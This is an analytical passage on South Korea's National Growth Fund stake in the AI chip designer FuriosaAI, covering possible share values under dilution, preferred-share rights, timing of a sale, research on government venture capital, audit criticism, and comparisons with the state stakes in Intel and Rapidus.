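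The schedule looks optimistic. Samples are due in the first half of 2028, according to TechIntelPro's *FuriosaAI partners with Broadcom for inference platform*. RNGD took twenty months to go from first samples to mass production. If the new chip, which is much larger and more complicated, took as long, mass production would begin between September 2029 and February 2030. FuriosaAI would have to rely on RNGD until then, while Nvidia kept releasing new GPUs. The Next Web's *South Korea’s FuriosaAI brings its Nvidia-challenger chips to Europe* already describes FuriosaAI's cards as smaller and slower than Nvidia's.

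### What could the fund's shares be worth?

The table shows the value of the fund's 9.7% stake at three possible listing values. The third column assumes that new shares sold at or before the listing make up 15% of the enlarged company, which would reduce the fund's stake to 8.3%.

The last column is a rough estimate of the sales needed to support each value if a card sells for 10 million won ($7,600) and investors value FuriosaAI at ten times its yearly sales. Both the price and the multiple are invented for illustration.

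| Company's value at listing (trillion won) | Fund's stake without dilution (billion won) | Fund's stake after 15% dilution (billion won) | Value per won invested, after dilution | Cards sold per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 166 | 0.45 | 20,000 |
| 3.8 | 370 | 315 | 0.85 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 974 | 828 | 2.24 | 100,000 |

On these assumptions, FuriosaAI would have to sell nearly all the cards it plans to make in 2027 to keep its present valuation. To be worth 10 trillion won, it would need two and a half times that output or a much more expensive product, such as the third-generation chip. If investors paid twenty times sales, half as many cards would be enough, but buyers of newly listed shares may not keep paying that much.

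With 15% dilution, the fund breaks even if FuriosaAI lists at 4.47 trillion won, 18% above the Series D valuation. Also covering the five years of bond interest estimated earlier, 55.5 billion won, would raise the break-even value to 5.1 trillion won.

In the table's best case, the fund would sell its shares for 828 billion won after five years, a good return of about 17% a year before interest. The profit of 458 billion won would come to roughly 9,000 won ($7) for each person in South Korea.

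Dilution could well exceed 15%. 이 reported that FuriosaAI was preparing a research and development plan of more than a trillion won, including the National Growth Fund's money. The Series D raised 820 billion won, part of which has to pay for making RNGD. Unless sales grow quickly, the company will probably need to sell more shares before the new chip earns anything. Two dilutions of 15% would reduce the fund's stake to 7.0%, worth 704 billion won if the company were valued at 10 trillion won.

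### What would preferred shares protect?

The fund almost certainly holds redeemable convertible preferred shares, whose detailed terms are private. The right to sell them back to the company doesn't guarantee repayment, because South Korea's Commercial Act allows a company to redeem such shares only out of distributable profits. These are roughly its net assets minus its share capital and the reserves it must keep, so past losses reduce them. Shareholders can sometimes vote to release part of those reserves, which may make redemption legal, but the company would still need the cash.

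The right is therefore weakest when the fund would most want to use it, because FuriosaAI probably could not buy the shares back if it kept losing money. If the company became very profitable, the fund would do better to convert its shares and sell them on the stock market. Redemption would help mainly if the company earned steady profits but stayed small and never listed.

A right to be paid first would be more useful if FuriosaAI were sold at a low price. Suppose a buyer paid 600 billion won, half of Meta's reported offer. The fund would get 58 billion won if it held ordinary shares, 271 billion if all the Series D investors were paid before anyone else, and 191 billion if they ranked equally with the earlier investors who had put in about 340 billion.

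That protection depends on the contract covering a takeover. A preference that applies only when a company closes down would not help if the buyer paid shareholders directly for their shares. If FuriosaAI did close down, its lenders, employees and suppliers would be paid before any shareholder. It has no factory to sell, so it might have little left except unsold cards, patents and cash.

Investors normally convert preferred shares into ordinary ones when a company lists, and then lose both rights. An adjustable conversion ratio could still protect the fund, if its contract has one. With full adjustment, the fund's shares would be worth 370 billion won even if the company listed at a value of 2 trillion won. If the other Series D investors had the same terms, they and the fund would together own 41% of the company instead of 21.6%.

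### When could the state sell?

FuriosaAI is aiming for a stock market listing in the second half of 2028, 박 reported in July. It wants to increase sales first, because investors in a listing might not accept the valuation set by private investors. In July the company expected to receive the last Series D payments in early August, but it did not complete the round until the end of October.

If both schedules hold, FuriosaAI will list soon after the first samples of its third-generation chip and before the chip brings in much revenue. Investors would judge the new chip largely on test results. Listing later would give them sales figures but tie up the fund's money past 2028.

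Rebellions intends to list first, on the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock market, in the first half of 2027. It has chosen JPMorgan and Samsung Securities to manage the listing and may seek an American listing later, according to *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* (황, 2026). The KOSPI listing would show what the public will pay for a company similar to FuriosaAI. Because the fund also owns part of Rebellions, it could also give the state its first chance to sell shares in a chip designer.

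FuriosaAI's press release mentions no limit on when the fund may sell, but the Korea Exchange requires the largest shareholder of a newly listed company to keep its shares for a set period. The fund and KDB, which manages it, together own about 13% of FuriosaAI, slightly more than Paik's estimated 12%. If the exchange counted them as one shareholder, the rule could apply to them. The banks managing the listing might also ask for a promise not to sell.

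Even without a formal limit, the fund could not sell its whole stake at once without pushing down the price. If FuriosaAI listed at 3.8 trillion won and 0.5% of its shares changed hands each day, daily trading would be worth 19 billion won. If the fund kept its sales to a tenth of that, it would need about 165 trading days, or eight months, to sell its diluted stake. It could sell faster by offering large blocks to other investors, usually at a discount.

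## Is buying shares a sound way for a government to support a chip company?

Buying shares suits FuriosaAI better than lending to it, because a chip designer with no factory and few sales cannot easily promise repayments. Shares also give taxpayers part of any gain. This purchase is less clearly sound, because the state supplied at least half of the round, and research on government venture capital is more favourable to smaller public contributions.

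### Why might private investors provide too little?

Economists often justify public investment by pointing to benefits that a company's shareholders cannot collect. Suppose a chip project costs 100 billion won, has a 40% chance of earning 200 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. The expected return is 80 billion, so a private investor declines. But the project might also bring 30 billion won of benefits to others, for example by training engineers who later join other firms. The expected benefit to the country would then be 110 billion won, which is more than the project costs, so the government has a reason to help.

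The amount of money is a separate problem, because venture funds usually limit how much they put into one company so that a single failure cannot ruin them. A fund with 500 billion won and a 10% limit could invest 50 billion won in FuriosaAI, so raising 820 billion won would take more than sixteen such funds. When FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon visited FuriosaAI in May, he said the financial sector should look beyond financial statements and collateral and learn to recognise the potential of technology, data and talent, The Asia Business Daily reported.

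Critics usually object that officials are bad at recognising a company's potential. Officials may not learn for years whether they chose well, and their own money is not at risk. The National Growth Fund tries to address this with a matching condition, which requires private investors to commit first.

That condition is sensible, but it undercuts the argument about wider benefits. No private investor would pay the full price for the project in the example, so a fund that follows private investors would never back it. Any company that meets the condition has already attracted private investors, so the state can only increase the amount it raises. That is still a reasonable case for investing in FuriosaAI, which needed far more than it had ever raised before. Without the state, it might have raised less and made fewer RNGD chips, or started work on the next chip later.

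### Who gets the gain, and who takes the loss?

The government could have given FuriosaAI the 370 billion won as a grant or lent it the money. The table shows what the state would get back after five years, in billions of won. The loan carries simple interest of 2% a year, and the shares undergo the 15% dilution assumed earlier.

| Outcome for FuriosaAI | Grant | Loan | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
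| Fails and leaves nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists at 2 trillion won | 0 | 407 | 166 |
| Lists at 10 trillion won | 0 | 407 | 828 |

The government will earn more from the shares than it would have from the loan only if FuriosaAI does very well. But the loan would have cost the company 7.4 billion won a year in interest, more than its 2025 sales, and it could have paid that interest only out of the borrowed money.

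The government could also have ordered chips. At the invented price used earlier, 10 million won per card, 370 billion won would buy 37,000 cards, nearly all of FuriosaAI's planned output for 2027. The state would own computing hardware it could use, and FuriosaAI could show its suppliers that it had a large customer. But payment on delivery would do little to help develop the third-generation chip, and the state would be left with unused cards if nobody wanted to run models on them.

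If the shares lose their value, the state bears the loss. The fund could absorb the loss of FuriosaAI alone. KDB expects to sell up to 18 trillion won of the fund's bonds in 2027 (류, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*), and the FuriosaAI investment equals about 2% of that. But the fund's share purchases are much more concentrated. At the end of November, 박 reported that FuriosaAI and Rebellions together accounted for 40.4% of the direct investment that the public fund had approved in 2026. That implies a total of about 1.5 trillion won, with FuriosaAI alone making up 24%. The two companies sell similar chips and need the same scarce memory, so both could easily do badly in the same year.

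Ordinary savers have recently become less willing to take this kind of risk. In October they did not buy all of the second batch of the programme's savings product, even though the state takes the first losses, according to 김 (2026), in *'정부가 손실 먼저 떠안는데'…2차 국민성장펀드 완판 실패한 이유*. The first batch had sold out while the stock market was rising. Unlike these savers, taxpayers could not choose whether to invest in FuriosaAI.

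### Did public money attract private money?

Foreign investors put $110 million into FuriosaAI after the National Growth Fund's committee approved the fund's investment in May. This is the order of events the government hopes for, but it does not prove that the foreign investors invested because of the approval.

Some of those investors were probably in talks already. When the committee voted, Digital Today listed "overseas investors" among those expected to supply the private half of the round. The private total also stayed at about 400 billion won between May and October. If the approval had attracted many new investors, that total should have risen, unless others dropped out.

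An investor could have joined in September because FuriosaAI was becoming more attractive for other reasons. It was delivering RNGD in quantity and winning customers, and Nvidia's deal with Groq had shown that even the market leader wanted specialised inference chips.

Investors who signed up before the vote may still have done so because they expected the state to invest too. The fund had backed Rebellions in March, and by April the financial press expected it to back FuriosaAI next. The investors' original offers would be better evidence than the dates, because they would show whether any were conditional on the state's money. It would also be useful to compare FuriosaAI with a similar company that raised money without the state, but Rebellions, the closest match, had state money too.

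At the National Assembly's annual audit of the FSC on 8 October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jun-tae alleged favouritism because the state had committed 370 billion won before all the private money was certain. Lee replied that FuriosaAI had already secured most of the private money, according to 박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 심사ㆍ특혜 의혹 도마⋯이억원 “운용 더 신경 쓰겠다” [국감]*. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouritism, but it weakens the government's own case. If most of the money was secured before the vote, the vote can have attracted only the rest, apart from whatever investors had committed in anticipation.

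### Did the state push up the price?

Public money can also make shares more expensive. A company with a fixed number of shares to sell can charge more when a large new buyer appears, and a government buyer may care more about supporting the industry than about its return. If the state's participation raised FuriosaAI's share price by 20%, the fund paid 370 billion won for shares that would otherwise have cost 308 billion. The 62 billion difference would be a subsidy to the company and its earlier shareholders.

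Nobody has shown that government money inflated FuriosaAI's valuation, and foreign investors bought into the round too. But the usual check, a comparison with similar companies, works poorly here because the National Growth Fund was also a large buyer in the closest South Korean comparison. That was Rebellions' round two months earlier, at a pre-money valuation of 2.7 trillion won against FuriosaAI's 3 trillion. In November, 박 described growing doubts about whether the two companies' valuations could rise further.

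### What does research on government venture capital find?

The best-known international study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), compared more than 20,000 companies that received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as successful if it listed on a stock market or was bought by another company. Companies with a moderate share of government venture capital did better than those with only private money, but companies with a large share did worse.

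The study concluded that hidden differences between the companies could not explain its results. To test whether governments had chosen different kinds of companies, it used instrumental variables, a method that looks for differences in public funding unrelated to a company's quality.

FuriosaAI looks more like the companies that did worse. The state supplied between 51% and 60% of the Series D and at least 41% of all the money FuriosaAI has raised. Brander and colleagues found that the poor results came mostly when private venture capital was plentiful, as it was for AI companies in 2026. The good results came only from investment firms that governments supported but did not own outright, whereas the state owns both KDB and the fund that KDB manages.

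The National Growth Fund can also invest through privately managed funds, which is closer to the successful model. But the managers of earlier policy funds made investments far too small for a company that needed hundreds of billions of won.

The study is also an imperfect guide to FuriosaAI because probably few of the companies in it needed so much money before their first large sales. Its measure of success also differs from the government's aim. If FuriosaAI listed in 2028 and then sold few chips, it would count as a success in the study, but South Korea would still depend on Nvidia.

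The published version more strongly supports the idea that public money adds to private money. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015), under the same title, found that companies with both public and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only public ones. Markets with more government venture capital also had more venture-backed companies and more funding per company. This suggests that public money does not usually displace private investors, although governments may also choose to invest where private investors are already active.

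But an earlier study of Canada, *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), found signs that government-backed funds crowded out private investment and gave companies less effective help than private funds did. Many of those government-backed funds raised money from savers by offering tax credits, so they resemble the National Growth Fund's savings product more than its purchase of FuriosaAI shares.

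Who leads an investment may also matter. In a 2014 study of European high-tech companies, Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu found that government venture capital alone had a negligible effect on sales growth. Joint public and private investment increased sales, but only when a private investor led. In FuriosaAI's round, the National Growth Fund invested two and a half times as much as all the foreign investors together. The fund was the dominant buyer, though a private investor may still have negotiated the price.

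More recent work suggests that government money can deter private partners. In a field experiment in China, published in 2024, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked private fund managers to rate profiles of hypothetical investors, promising to match them with real investors of the kind they preferred. On average the managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Political interference is probably a greater worry in China than in South Korea, and several foreign investors were willing to join FuriosaAI's round alongside the state.

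South Korea's earlier funds offer rougher evidence. Park Jun-tae told the audit that 17 New Deal programme funds had reached the end of their terms and that eight had lost money. Those eight lost about 20.5 billion won, of which the government absorbed 13.9 billion, or 68%. This shows that taxpayers bear a large part of the losses when the state promises to take them first. Park did not compare these losses with the gains of the other nine funds, so it is unclear whether the programme lost money overall.

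In another case from the October audits, a manager investing for the Korea Fund of Funds, an older state programme, allegedly failed to report for about four and a half years that a key employee had left. The agency in charge did not notice, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 모태펀드 핵심인력 퇴사 4년 반 몰랐다…벤처투자 관리 부실 지적*. Buying FuriosaAI's shares directly avoids relying on an outside manager, but KDB must monitor a complicated chip company itself.

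### What did critics say about FuriosaAI?

Most of the criticism in 2026 was about the National Growth Fund as a whole, and little of it dealt with FuriosaAI's chips or finances. The People Power Party, the main opposition party, made the sharpest criticism at the October audit. The party had helped sponsor the law behind the fund a year earlier, so its lawmakers were attacking how the government ran the fund more than the idea itself.

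Park Jun-tae said the fund management committee, which makes the final decisions, was in effect a rubber stamp. *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란···이억원 "자금 운용 더 신경 쓸 것"* (박, 2026) reported that the committee had approved all 30 proposals put to it. If each proposal had an independent 90% chance of approval, all 30 would be approved only about 4% of the time. The committee therefore either refuses very little or sees only proposals that officials expect it to approve. Early filtering is normal in large institutions, but it means that the important decisions are made before proposals reach the committee.

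Some members of the investment deliberation committee, which reviews proposals first, opposed the FuriosaAI purchase. Lee said at the audit that these were the views of individual members and not of the committee. More than four months after the decision, another opposition lawmaker, Song Eon-seok, asked the FSC for documents showing how it had dealt with the objections to FuriosaAI and Upstage. Publishing the objections, with commercial secrets removed, would let outsiders see whether the dissenters were worried about the price, the technology or something else.

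Park also said some committee members had interests in companies seeking money. Members with a conflict must sit out the decision, but Park complained that they could still eat with their colleagues before and after the meeting. Lee said the fund had safeguards and promised to manage the money more carefully. The press accounts do not link any member's conflict to FuriosaAI. *Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) describes separate conflict-of-interest claims in June that concerned Upstage and raised questions about its valuation.

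Song's complaint about regional bias was weaker. By Song's figures, greater Seoul had received 55.4% of approved money and the rest of the country 44.6%, which is above the fund's 40% target. The south-west had received 28.7% and the south-east, which includes Song's constituency, only 7.9%.

Criticism continued after FuriosaAI closed its round. 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reports growing calls for the government to settle the National Growth Fund's investment principles before expanding it, as the government plans to supply 40 trillion won through the fund in 2027. One useful principle would be to limit the state's share of any round, counting investments by state banks' subsidiaries toward that share.

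### Can the state be owner, regulator and customer?

The government now has interests in FuriosaAI that can conflict. The FSC oversees the fund that owns the shares and also regulates the stock market on which FuriosaAI hopes to list. FuriosaAI will have to file its prospectus with the FSC, whose programme would gain from a high listing price. A regulator can separate these roles, but investors will want to know how the FSC will do so.

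Public purchases of chips create a similar problem. The state is an investor in the National AI Computing Centre, which will choose between GPUs and NPUs. If the market valued FuriosaAI at ten times its sales, an extra 10 billion won a year in public orders would add 100 billion won to the company's value and 15 billion won to the state's combined stake of about 15%. The state's paper gain would exceed its spending on those orders for the year, even if the chips were worse than Nvidia's. Independent tests and open bidding would make such orders easier to defend.

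Ownership is also a clumsy way to keep FuriosaAI South Korean. The state has too few votes to block a merger, and export or technology laws may let it do so without owning any shares. A foreign company could also hire FuriosaAI's engineers without buying the company. If the government blocks a sale, private shareholders lose a chance to sell their shares, and future investors may pay less for companies in the same position.

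### How do Intel and Rapidus compare?

The United States and Japan have also bought shares in chip companies, and both have disclosed some of the rights they received as shareholders. The United States invested in Intel, which designs and manufactures processors, and Japan invested in Rapidus, a young company trying to mass-produce advanced chips for other firms.

| | FuriosaAI (2026) | Intel (August 2025) | Rapidus (February 2026) |
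|---|---|---|---|
| State's purchase | 420 billion won ($317 million) | $8.9 billion | 100 billion yen (about $640 million) |
| Size | 11.1% of the company | 9.9% of the company | 37% of a 267.6 billion yen round |
| Price | 3.8 trillion won post-money valuation | $20.47 a share, 17% below the market price | Unlisted, so no market price |
| Main published right | Preferred shares, detailed terms private | Option to buy 5% more if Intel gives up control of its factories | Veto over major decisions |

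The American government was able to bargain for its discount because the $8.9 billion consisted of grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive for nothing. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its option to buy more shares at $20 each applies if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories the government cares about.

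Japan's shareholding in Rapidus is small compared with its subsidies to the company, which had passed 1.7 trillion yen before the share purchase. Japan can veto certain decisions because it holds a "golden share", which gives its holder that right however few votes it has. For a government that mainly wants to prevent a foreign takeover, a golden share is more useful than a tenth of the company. If the National Growth Fund negotiated an equivalent right over FuriosaAI, it could publish that clause without revealing anything about the company's chips or customers.
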